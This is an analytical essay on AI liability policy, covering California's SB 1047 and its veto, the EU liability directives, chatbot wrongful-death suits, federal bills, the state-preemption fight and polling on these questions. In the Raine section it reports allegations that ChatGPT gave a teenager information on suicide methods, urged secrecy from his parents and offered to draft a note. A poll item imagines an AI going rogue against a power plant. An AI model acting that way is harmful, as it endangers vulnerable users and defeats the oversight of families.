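The comparison with a motor is much better for models like Llama, because a developer that has published a model cannot supervise the copies or take them back. The bill dealt with this partly through a spending threshold. Anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model (training it further for a particular purpose) became a developer with duties of their own. If the fine-tuning cost less, the original developer had to take reasonable care over the modified copies too. It was not responsible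 if its model had made no material contribution to the harm, or had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

House Science Committee Democrats told Wiener that developers would respond by no longer releasing such models. That fear was reasonable, because if a user can easily strip out every safeguard, keeping a very dangerous model private may be the only way to take reasonable care with it. Ng's point about guarantees is weaker, because reasonable care does not require guaranteeing that nobody will misuse the product.

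The public seems unpersuaded by the tool argument, at least for chatbots. In a later national poll by The Argument, 79% of respondents thought companies definitely or probably should be liable when people follow a chatbot's advice and come to harm. But the question was about a company's own chatbot, so the poll does not show whether people would hold Meta liable for a copy of Llama that someone else had altered.

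### How the companies narrowed the bill

In an August 2 letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI companies, argued that the bill created new civil liability. It pointed out that contracts usually govern the use of software and tend to bar negligence claims for purely financial losses. This argument applies poorly to the bill's main subject, since the victims of a biological weapon would have suffered more than financial loss and would probably have had no contract with the developer. The firm had a stronger case about the penalties, which were new, and about a requirement that developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.

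As then drafted, the bill allowed the state to seek large penalties from a company with inadequate precautions even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic's letter argued that this was premature because nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so officials might insist on the wrong ones. Anthropic wanted the state to make companies publish their safety protocols and be honest about them, but otherwise to hold them liable mainly after a catastrophe, if a poor protocol had materially contributed to it.

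Wiener amended the bill on August 15. The table compares the June version with the amended one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described the June version, and Calvin explained the amended version on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

| | June 2024 | After the August amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the developer | "Reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
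| Civil penalties | Possible without any harm | Only after harm, or for an imminent threat |
| False statements about compliance | Perjury | No new criminal liability |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, under a new board |

The change from assurance to care matters because a developer can take every sensible precaution and still be unable to guarantee how an unpredictable model will behave. It also brought the bill into line with ordinary negligence law. Contrary to what Anthropic wanted, the attorney general could still ask a court to intervene before any harm occurred, and the deadline for reporting incidents stayed at 72 hours rather than being extended to 15 days. Anthropic (2024) then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this.

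These amendments went against what Californians had just told a pollster. On August 4 and 5, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), the think tank behind the 73% liability poll of 2023, asked 1,000 voters about Anthropic's proposals. Only 17% wanted companies to be liable only after a catastrophe, while 69% wanted the state to enforce safety standards beforehand. On the Frontier Model Division, 56% wanted to keep it and 16% wanted to remove it. The companies objected in detail to particular clauses and got several of them changed. Few voters are likely to have had firm opinions about a Frontier Model Division, though, since a third of respondents had told AIPI a month earlier that they were not sure whether they wanted one.

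### Support of 77%, or 28%

Four polls show how far the wording of a question could move support for the bill.

| Pollster and month (2024) | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose | Neither | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | None against | 77% | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| AIPI, July | For and against | 59% | 20% | 22% | 75% |
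| Bold Decision, August | Only against | 28% | 46% | 26% | 38% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, September | For and against | 62% | 25% | 13% | 71% |

The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, commissioned the May poll. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) described a proposal to make companies test their most powerful systems before release. If testing showed that a system could shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons, the company would have to add reasonable safeguards or face action by the attorney general. The description mentioned no costs or objections. Few people would oppose reasonable safeguards against biological weapons, so it is surprising that support was not higher.

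Opponents of SB 1047 had their own poll, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024). The polling firm Bold Decision first told people that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs, and asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry. Its next question described SB 1047 as creating an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and included no argument in favour of the bill. In that question, Bold Decision told people that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not implementing "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave.

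The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted this result and told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language. The question's reference to an agency was fair, since Wiener did not remove the Frontier Model Division from the bill until three days after the interviews ended. The part about start-ups was misleading, because fines that large could apply only to models far too expensive for a small start-up to train. Wiener said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Even with this wording, the poll did not find a majority against the bill.

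The two polls interviewed different samples three months apart, so wording may not explain the whole 49-point gap. But both polls sampled Californians likely to vote that November, and it is hard to think of anything besides wording that could explain most of the difference. A proper test would randomly assign the two descriptions to people in the same survey.

People also answer questions about subjects they have no opinion on, and researchers call these answers non-attitudes. In an American experiment published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it. When a poll offers no "not sure" option, people without an opinion tend to base their guesses on the information in the question.

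AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), the July poll, shows the effect within one sample. When the options included "not sure", 59% supported the bill. Another question asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, and the results list no "not sure" answers. Sixty percent chose "just right", which is an easy answer for someone with no opinion, and 25% chose "not aggressive enough". A campaigner could therefore say that 85% of Californians did not think the bill went too far, although more than a fifth of the same people had answered "not sure" when asked whether they supported it.

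The same problem can create a false trend. AIPI's figure for support rose from 59% in July to 65% in early August, but opposition also rose, from 20% to 25%, because far fewer people were undecided. Among those who took a side, support fell from 75% to 72%.

The September poll is the most useful of the four because AIPI's director worked on the questions with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation who had opposed the bill. Their description of the bill included the objection that it could concentrate power in the industry by harming open-source AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it* reports that 62% were in favour and 25% against, close to the result in July. This is good evidence that AIPI's earlier majority did not depend on slanted wording.

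The same respondents then learned who was on each side. Supporters included Elon Musk, the *Los Angeles Times* and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Critics included the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi and many AI start-ups and investors. This time 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the critics, which cut the lead from 37 points to 15. Compared with the first question, support fell by 18 points among Democrats and 6 points among Republicans. Democrats may have been following Pelosi or reacting against Musk. The names may not explain the whole change, because the second question also included further arguments. Still, an issue on which the parties agree can become partisan once well-known politicians take sides, and support that shifts this easily gives a legislator limited protection.

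### What the polls could tell a legislator

A California legislator could reasonably conclude from these polls that voters leaned towards the bill, even after hearing a fair version of the case against it. The legislator could also see that a hostile advertising campaign might reduce that support. The polls could not settle most of the choices in the bill itself. For example, about 70% of respondents in July wanted to hold developers liable for catastrophic harms caused by their models, but the question did not distinguish negligence from strict liability.

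The July survey also asked whether people would be more or less likely to vote for a state representative who supported the bill. Thirty-eight percent said more likely, 16% said less likely, and 47% said it would make no difference, so voting for the bill seemed fairly safe. The 38% probably overstates the electoral benefit, because people who have just answered a dozen questions about SB 1047 are thinking about it more than they would in a polling booth. Even then, their interest was limited, since 59% supported the bill but only 47% thought their representatives should vote for it, and 38% were not sure.

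Supporters of SB 1047 kept publishing polls showing high support until Newsom decided on the bill. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported that 80% of registered voters nationwide wanted him to sign it. The release gave the sample size (1,136) but not the question, and most respondents could not vote in California.

### The votes and the veto

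The state Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on May 21, 2024. David Binder Research was still interviewing voters that day, so its 77% figure cannot have influenced the vote. After the amendments, the Assembly passed the bill by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Bustamante's summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory. Overriding a governor's veto requires two thirds of each house. The Senate vote met that threshold, but the Assembly vote was six short.

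The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's action fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive organisation. Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed the bill, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and several trade associations opposed it. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that Andreessen Horowitz had set up a website with a form letter opposing the bill for Californians to send to their representatives.

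Other lobbying was less public. The American Prospect reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and friend of Newsom's, to seek a veto. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, hired its first California lobbyist, who also had close ties to the governor. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged Newsom to reject the bill. Three of them, who represented parts of Silicon Valley, had received about $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and software companies in groups that opposed the bill. That total includes donations from employees. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which relied on anonymous supporters of the bill, the most influential opponent was Ron Conway, an investor who had helped Newsom survive a recall election in 2021. Opponents could clearly reach Newsom easily, but these connections don't establish what persuaded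 him.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He wrote that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, so strict standards would apply even to a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. He did not reject state regulation. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

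Newsom's first objection is an odd reason for a veto, because if small models are also dangerous, a legislature can add rules for them without removing the duty on large ones. Astral Codex Ten argues that most critics feared the bill would regulate too many models, and that hardly anyone opposed it for regulating too few. Newsom's second objection, that the law should regulate uses of AI, is more coherent, and Ng shared it. But the bill addressed dangers such as terrorists adapting a powerful model, and terrorists would ignore rules about use.

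Newsom mentioned neither liability nor the polls, so it would be wrong to read his veto as a rejection of liability in principle, although that was its effect. In *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), Economic Security California Action accused him of ignoring public support for the bill. He had little electoral reason to follow public opinion. Term limits prevented him from running for governor again, few voters were likely to remember the bill, and he could still present himself as a regulator because he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous month. California's later AI statutes were narrower.

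### Two directives in Brussels

The European Union had begun earlier, in September 2022, when the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed two directives on the same day. A directive tells member states what their own laws must achieve. One, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to win negligence-type claims over AI. The other revised the EU's product liability rules, which dated from 1985.

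The AI Liability Directive addressed the difficulty of proving what had happened inside a system that nobody fully understands. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and let them presume part of the causal link. Companies' duties would still have come from other law. If Winters had sued under these rules, he would have had to show that OpenAI breached a duty meant to prevent his kind of injury, that the breach had probably influenced ChatGPT's answer, and that the answer led to the injury. The court could then have presumed that the breach produced the answer if it thought that link too hard for him to prove, and OpenAI would have had to disprove it.

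On February 11, 2025, the Commission announced in its work programme for the year that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the European Parliament and the member states' governments. It added that it would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. The Commission was then trying to simplify EU regulation to make European companies more competitive. Axel Voss, the German conservative handling the directive in Parliament, objected that the withdrawal would benefit large technology companies. On the same day, the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European technology regulation at a summit in Paris. The Commission had prepared its work programme before the speech, and member states had shown little enthusiasm for the directive, so the timing is weak evidence that American pressure caused the withdrawal.

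The revised Product Liability Directive passed, with Parliament approving it in March 2024 by 543 votes to 6. Member states must apply it from December 9, 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, so European claimants do not have to win the argument that Winters faces in California. They must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. A court can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

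Under the directive, manufacturers can normally escape liability for a defect that did not exist when they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, that was still within their control. This rule is similar to The Argument's reply to Ng, since the company that runs a chatbot can keep changing it after release.

The new product liability rules cover death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data. They do not compensate people who have only lost money or job applicants rejected by a biased hiring system, both of whom the withdrawn AI Liability Directive could have helped. It is also unclear how the rules apply to advice given by software, because they treat software as a product but not information. A European court hearing a case like *Winters* might therefore have to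 draw a distinction similar to the one the American court drew in *Garcia*, between a chatbot's design and what it expresses.

Europeans also wanted safeguards. In the best-known EU survey of the period, a Eurobarometer survey that the Commission published two days after announcing the withdrawal, 84% thought AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency, while 62% viewed robots and AI at work positively. Like the American polls of 2023, it found that people who liked the technology also wanted controls on it. It did not ask respondents to choose a liability rule.

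The public played a more visible part in the drafting. The Commission held a consultation on liability in late 2021 and early 2022 and received 233 responses. Citizens and consumer groups overwhelmingly wanted help for victims who could not prove their case, while businesses asked for narrower measures that would not hold back innovation. The Commission chose to ease the burden of proof and postpone a decision on strict liability for AI. Respondents chose to take part, so their answers are evidence of what organised and interested groups wanted rather than of pressure from voters. The final outcome of both directives shows no clear sign of such pressure.

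## 2025: deaths linked to chatbots and the fight over state AI laws

In 2025 the American debate about AI liability shifted from the hypothetical catastrophes that SB 1047 addressed to deaths that families blamed on chatbots. That year, Republican leaders in Washington tried three times to stop states from regulating AI, through a budget bill, the annual defence bill and an executive order. Congress left the measure out of both bills, and President Trump signed the order in December.

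### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Fortune (2025) noted that this was not the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company. Megan Garcia had already sued Character Technologies over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. But ChatGPT had far more users than any other chatbot, and the Raines had a detailed record of their son's conversations with it.

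According to the family's *First Amended Complaint* (2025), Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon confided in it about suicide. The Raines allege that it gave him information about methods, urged him to hide his intentions from his family and offered to draft a note. They say OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

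The complaint traces this to two decisions by OpenAI. In May 2024, five days before launching the model Adam used, the company allegedly dropped a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm and told the chatbot never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of prohibited content.

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), in a University of Minnesota law journal, describes such suits as applying familiar tort doctrines to a new situation. The Raines plead negligence and strict product liability, and under each they claim that the design was defective and the warnings inadequate. In the negligence claims, they argue that OpenAI owed all foreseeable users reasonable care in designing ChatGPT to prevent foreseeable harm to vulnerable people such as minors, and that it owed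 users and their families adequate warnings.

According to the complaint, a careful company would have tested the model thoroughly before launch, stopped conversations about self-harm, checked users' ages and offered parental controls. A legislature could write these steps into a statutory duty of care. The Raines also say that ChatGPT already cut off requests for copyrighted material. If that is true, it is hard for OpenAI to argue that it could not have cut off conversations about suicide.

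OpenAI answered in November that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). It also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and accused the company of finding fault in everyone else, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). A company that uses this kind of defence invites jurors to assign part of the blame to the victim, as some mock jurors did in Nguyen and colleagues' study.

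On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said that some of its safeguards might not work in longer conversations, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. That statement supports the family's account of how ChatGPT failed, but it does not show what OpenAI knew before Adam died, which matters more for foreseeability.

No jury has heard these claims. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until the courts assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By December there were 33, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported, and the two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Garcia's case settled before the court reached the merits, according to an analysis for companies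 on Mondaq, so no appeals court will rule on that question in that case.

### Parents before the Senate

On September 16, 2025, Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. A Texas mother, appearing as Jane Doe, described how her son harmed himself after using a character chatbot.

Companies have a harder time answering cases like these than they had arguing against SB 1047. Andrew Ng's comparison with an electric motor does not fit a chatbot that its own developer runs. Opponents could not call the harm speculative, and the parents were asking for a kind of lawsuit that courts have heard for generations. A senator who wanted to protect the companies would have had to explain why these families should not be able to sue.

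The "identifiable victim effect" is people's tendency to give more help to a specific person than to a larger number of anonymous people. In experiments on charitable giving, the effect is small on average, and a donation is a poor measure of how someone would vote on a bill. The hearing's effect on the agenda is easier to see than any effect on public opinion. Thirteen days after the hearing, Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill to make AI companies liable.

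The hearing probably did not change Hawley's mind, but the families gave him a better occasion to push for a policy he already favoured. In 2023 he had proposed barring AI companies from using Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from most suits over what their users post.

Attention to children may also lead to narrower laws. A law that protected only minors would not help the families of adults who died. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the motion to coordinate the suits, which summarizes eight of them. Five of the eight concerned deaths, and three of the people who died were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48.

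### Nine to one for the right to sue

That September the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, published *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*, a report on a poll of 2,000 voting-age Americans it had conducted with YouGov. In the poll, 90% agreed that families should be able to sue an AI company whose products had "contributed to harms" in their child, such as suicide, sexual exploitation, psychosis or addiction. Support was 95% among Kamala Harris voters and 88% among Trump voters.

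This question is more useful than the liability question in AIPI's 2023 poll because it specifies who would sue and for what. It describes a private right of action, which legislators had left out of SB 1047. The institute published the question's exact wording, but not the interview dates or a margin of error.

The wording favours agreement. Respondents had to assume that the product had contributed to the harm, which OpenAI disputes in *Raine*. The list of questions also starts with sexual conversations between chatbots and minors, so if people answered in that order, they already had child abuse in mind when they reached the question about the right to sue. That question mentioned no drawbacks, such as companies barring teenagers from their chatbots or raising prices.

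The same share of respondents, 90%, agreed that AI companies should have a legal duty to act in their users' best interests, as doctors and lawyers do for patients and clients. Lawyers call this a duty of loyalty, and it is much stricter than a duty of care. It could forbid a company from designing a chatbot to keep people talking for longer than is good for them, even if the company had taken reasonable steps to prevent injury. Respondents supported this stricter rule just as strongly as the right to sue, which suggests that many were expressing a general wish for companies to behave well.

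The institute called its results "a mandate" and warned against giving AI companies legal protection like Section 230. It had taken a side in the dispute, but bias could not plausibly explain a nine-to-one margin. Even if biased wording had shifted 20 points from opposition to support, 70% would still favour the right to sue. The poll is good evidence that very few Americans object to such suits in principle, but it does not measure how many would base their vote on the issue.

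### A bill to create liability and a bill to limit it

Hawley and Durbin called their bill the AI LEAD Act. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law, which would settle the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service for the suits it covered. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists four grounds on which people could sue a developer:

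- a defective design, if the plaintiff proves that a reasonable alternative was feasible;
- a failure to warn;
- a breach of an express warranty, meaning a specific promise about the product;
- strict liability.

Companies that deploy someone else's system could also be liable if they substantially modified it without permission or intentionally misused it. They could ask the court to dismiss them from the case if the developer was available to be sued and able to pay. Injured people could sue in federal court, individually or as a class, and so could state attorneys general and the US Attorney General. All of them would have four years to sue.

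Several provisions seem to address the defences in *Raine*. Developers could not enforce terms of use that waived users' rights or unreasonably restricted liability, and courts could not presume that a danger was open and obvious to someone under 18. Adam's family would still have to prove that ChatGPT's design caused his death. As an alternative design, they could cite the refusal rule that OpenAI had allegedly abandoned.

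The bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm. It would not cover the Raines' existing suit, but it could cover a later suit by another family whose child had died on the same day. Barnes & Thornburg warn that this could be unfair to companies, which would have to answer for past decisions under rules that did not exist at the time. They add that if a system keeps learning, it may be hard to say what counted as a defect at the time of sale. Other critics think the standards are too vague to guide developers, or fear they would discourage innovation.

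In June, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act, which would shield an AI developer from liability when a licensed professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser, used its product at work. To qualify, the developer would have to publish key design specifications and a model card, a document that describes what a model can and cannot do.

Suppose a doctor relies on an AI tool that misses a tumour. Under the RISE Act, the patient could sue the doctor but not a developer that had met the conditions, whereas the AI LEAD Act would let the patient sue the developer too. Lummis argued that professionals are responsible for the advice they give, and that the threat of lawsuits discourages innovation even when trained people use AI responsibly, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025).

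Her argument is strongest where a professional can check the output, as when a lawyer looks up a case that a chatbot cites. It is weaker where software reads scans better than the doctor does, because the doctor could not use a published list of the tool's limitations to identify which scans it had misread. The developer is then better placed to prevent the error, and the shield would reduce its incentive to do so.

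The two bills conflict over professional tools but not over consumer chatbots. The RISE Act would not have protected OpenAI against the Raines or Scott Winters, because neither claim involved a professional's use of ChatGPT. The Senate did not vote on either bill in 2025.

### The ten-year moratorium

A much broader protection for the industry came closer to passing. On May 22, 2025, the House narrowly approved a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI. PYMNTS reported that the ban covered rules on the design, performance, documentation and liability of AI systems. It exempted laws that apply to everyone, so families could probably still have sued for negligence. But states could not have enforced new liability rules written for AI, and Congress offered no federal rules to replace them.

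A week later, Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, published a poll showing opposition to the moratorium. It had already led a coalition of 77 organisations urging Congress to reject the measure. The polling firm Echelon Insights surveyed 1,022 voters, and 59% opposed putting the moratorium in the budget bill, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025). The survey also had questions that included an argument against the moratorium.

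| Position | All voters | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose putting a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the budget bill | 59% | 50% |
| Congress should not block state AI and technology rules, because this could weaken protections for children | 70% | 68% |
| AI is exciting but risky, and states should not have to "sit on the sidelines for a full decade" | 81% | 78% |

The question asked without any arguments is the best guide to what voters thought of the moratorium. Among Republicans, 50% opposed it and 31% supported it, so about a fifth took no side. Adding an argument against the moratorium raised opposition by 18 to 28 points among Republicans and by 11 to 22 points among all voters. Republicans were initially nine points less opposed than voters as a whole, but the gap shrank to two or three points once an argument was added.

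In the same poll, 52% said the provision made them less likely to support the budget bill, and 15% said it made them more likely. These figures probably overstate the political danger, because the bill also contained large changes to taxes and health care, and few voters would have judged it by a clause on AI.

Republicans were passing the bill through budget reconciliation, which avoids the filibuster and so requires only a simple majority in the Senate. Reconciliation is meant for budget matters, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort there, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. He then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to cut it to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day, saying it would still let technology companies exploit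 children and artists. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

That margin makes the opposition look more united than it was. Cruz himself voted for removal once he knew he had lost. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 Democrats and independents opposed the moratorium, four Republicans were enough to defeat it. Once those few had decided, the other Republicans had no reason to defend an unpopular provision.

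### The defence bill and the December order

In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill. Trump publicly urged Congress to override state AI laws with a single federal standard. The bill needed 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so even if every Republican senator voted for it, seven votes had to come from outside the party. Some Republicans openly opposed the plan, including Hawley and Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida. The leaders dropped it in early December.

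On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. He told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked officials to draft a federal law that would preempt state rules but leave some in place, including those on child safety.

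An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To block one, the Justice Department must persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and in 2025 there was no general federal AI statute. The order could still discourage legislators in states that rely on the money. It also showed the limits of the victories in Congress, because the president could keep pressuring states without winning a vote.

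### How AI divides the parties

Republican leaders wanted preemption, but many Republican officials did not. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff (who also wrote the study of Twitter messages) and Kaylyn Schiff study when AI policy becomes partisan. They combine a survey of 129 state legislators from 44 states, conducted in late 2021 and early 2022, with case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

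They identify four things that can trigger a partisan split: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which established policy area the issue falls into. Because AI affects so many areas, sponsors can often choose one where the parties are less divided. The researchers call this "subsystem shopping".

In Idaho, a 2019 bill about software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial originally required proof that the software was free of bias. After objections, its Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and argued only for making the software open to public inspection. The legislature passed the bill unanimously. In Illinois, a 2019 law that required employers using AI in job interviews to notify applicants and get their consent had support from both parties, but two years later some Republicans voted against an amendment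 that required certain employers to report applicants' race.

The survey found a similar pattern. About two-thirds of the legislators (65%) favoured starting to regulate AI now, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to lighter oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans also gave much more weight to the views of private companies.

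A Republican and a Democrat together sponsored the AI LEAD Act, and Trump voters and Harris voters both favoured the right to sue. The evidence above would suggest a partisan split, because liability is a forceful tool and sets businesses against the lawyers who sue them, an old partisan conflict. Child protection is the likely reason for the agreement. Many Republicans already want strict rules for technology companies when children are at risk, as they are when a chatbot harms a teenager. A bill about discrimination by hiring software would probably not attract the same coalition, even if it gave people the same right to sue.

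This application to 2025 is an inference, since the survey predates ChatGPT and the case studies cover 2019 to 2022. Only about 2% of the legislators the researchers contacted took part, and none were from California or Texas. The case studies also include only bills that passed, so they cannot show how often partisanship kills a bill. Jacobson and colleagues argue that early agreement on mild measures can be a "pseudo-consensus", which breaks down once legislators propose stronger ones. The nine-to-one support for families' right to sue could shrink in the same way when a bill specifies what companies must pay and for what.

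### Did public opinion stop preemption?

Public opinion favored the side that won in Congress. Besides the Common Sense Media poll, an Institute for Family Studies survey found that opponents of preemption outnumbered supporters by about three to one. The margin was nine to one in the institute's September poll, but that poll made people choose whether Congress should put first protecting children from addiction, sexual exploitation and suicide, or preventing state laws that could "burden tech companies and slow industry growth". Someone who wanted both would naturally choose protecting children, so the institute went too far when it cited that result as proof that voters did not want Congress to block the states.

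The deaths that drew the most attention in the autumn cannot explain the moratorium's first defeat, because the Senate removed it eight weeks before the Raines filed the best-known lawsuit and eleven weeks before the parents testified. Child safety was already part of the argument in June, however, and Garcia's case was public.

There is also little sign that voters were following the issue in the spring. The House passed the moratorium with little public debate, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had not known it was in the bill when she voted for it. Since some representatives missed the clause, it is unlikely that many constituents were pressing them about it.

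State officials were paying closer attention. In May, a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general urged Congress to reject the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, did the same in late June. In November, 36 attorneys general opposed preemption again. These officials had their own reason to object, because preemption would have taken power away from them. They also had direct access to the Republican senators whose votes mattered. Blackburn's state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and the moratorium could have threatened it.

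Governors and attorneys general also answer to voters, so their opposition cannot be fully separated from public opinion. A governor who defends state child-safety laws may be protecting the state's powers, responding to parents, or both. The letters would have been riskier to sign if most Republican voters had supported the moratorium. Public opinion probably made it safe for Republicans to oppose their leaders, and the states' own interests gave them the motive and organisation to do so.

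The concessions are better evidence of the public's influence than the votes. Cruz offered to exempt child-safety laws to save the moratorium, and Trump's order left them out of the preemption it proposed. Both men were trying to preserve as much preemption as they could, but they made exceptions on the subject where polls found the most agreement. Neither offered a similar exemption for state liability laws in general, although large majorities favoured liability too. Voters' support seems to have protected the rules they connected with children more than it protected other rules.

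### Is it easier to stop a shield than to create a duty?

In 2025, Congress twice rejected preemption of state AI laws, while the AI LEAD Act did not reach a vote. This fits the idea that public opinion is strong enough to block protections for industry but not to pass new duties. If so, liability supporters should expect to win when they oppose such protections and to lose most other fights.

However, any bill is easier to stop than to pass, whatever the public thinks of it, because it has to survive every veto point. This applies both to bills that create liability, such as the AI LEAD Act, and to bills that remove it, such as the RISE Act. Both stalled, and it didn't take a great public outcry to stop the RISE Act.

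The moratorium is a better test because it had unusual advantages. It had passed the House, was part of a bill the president badly wanted, and did not need 60 votes in the Senate. Inaction would not have stopped it, but opponents succeeded in removing it. The AI LEAD Act never had comparable advantages, so its failure is weak evidence of what public support could achieve for a bill that party leaders wanted.

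With every Democrat and independent on their side, opponents of the moratorium needed four Republican senators. With the same support, backers of the AI LEAD Act would have needed 13 to overcome a filibuster, and then a majority in the House and the president's signature. Public opinion that moved only a few Republicans could therefore defeat the moratorium without affecting whether the Act passed.

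Winning the defensive fights mattered to supporters of liability because states already had laws under which people and officials could sue. Several states later passed laws on chatbots, and attorneys general used their existing powers. In October 2026, eight attorneys general, seven of them Republicans, sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the suits mainly accused OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. Many of the claims resembled those that states had recently settled with Meta over social media, and none depended on Congress passing the AI LEAD Act.

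## Early 2026: whether voters would choose a candidate over AI liability

By the end of 2025, pollsters had found large majorities for AI liability, but they had seldom asked whether a candidate's position on it would change anyone's vote. The Institute for Family Studies, the conservative group that had found nine-to-one support for families' right to sue, asked voters this as the 2026 congressional elections approached. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes the institute's survey of almost 6,200 people, which had a national sample and larger samples in six states. Five of the states were Republican (Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah) and one was competitive (Michigan). The researchers picked states that had important elections coming or already had strong AI rules.

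### Which harms companies should pay for

About 80% of respondents nationwide wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children. The survey then described five things an AI system might do and asked whether the company should face "major financial fines or penalties". The shares in favour were:

- 70% if it convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide;
- 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist;
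- 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant;
- 58% if it caused a major error in a legal case;
- 43% if it gave a student incorrect study help.

Support fell from 70% in the worst cases to 43% in the mildest, so people were clearly paying some attention to the harm. But 43% is a lot of support for a major fine over bad homework advice. Some of those respondents probably dislike AI companies enough to penalise them for almost anything, and they are presumably part of the 70% as well.

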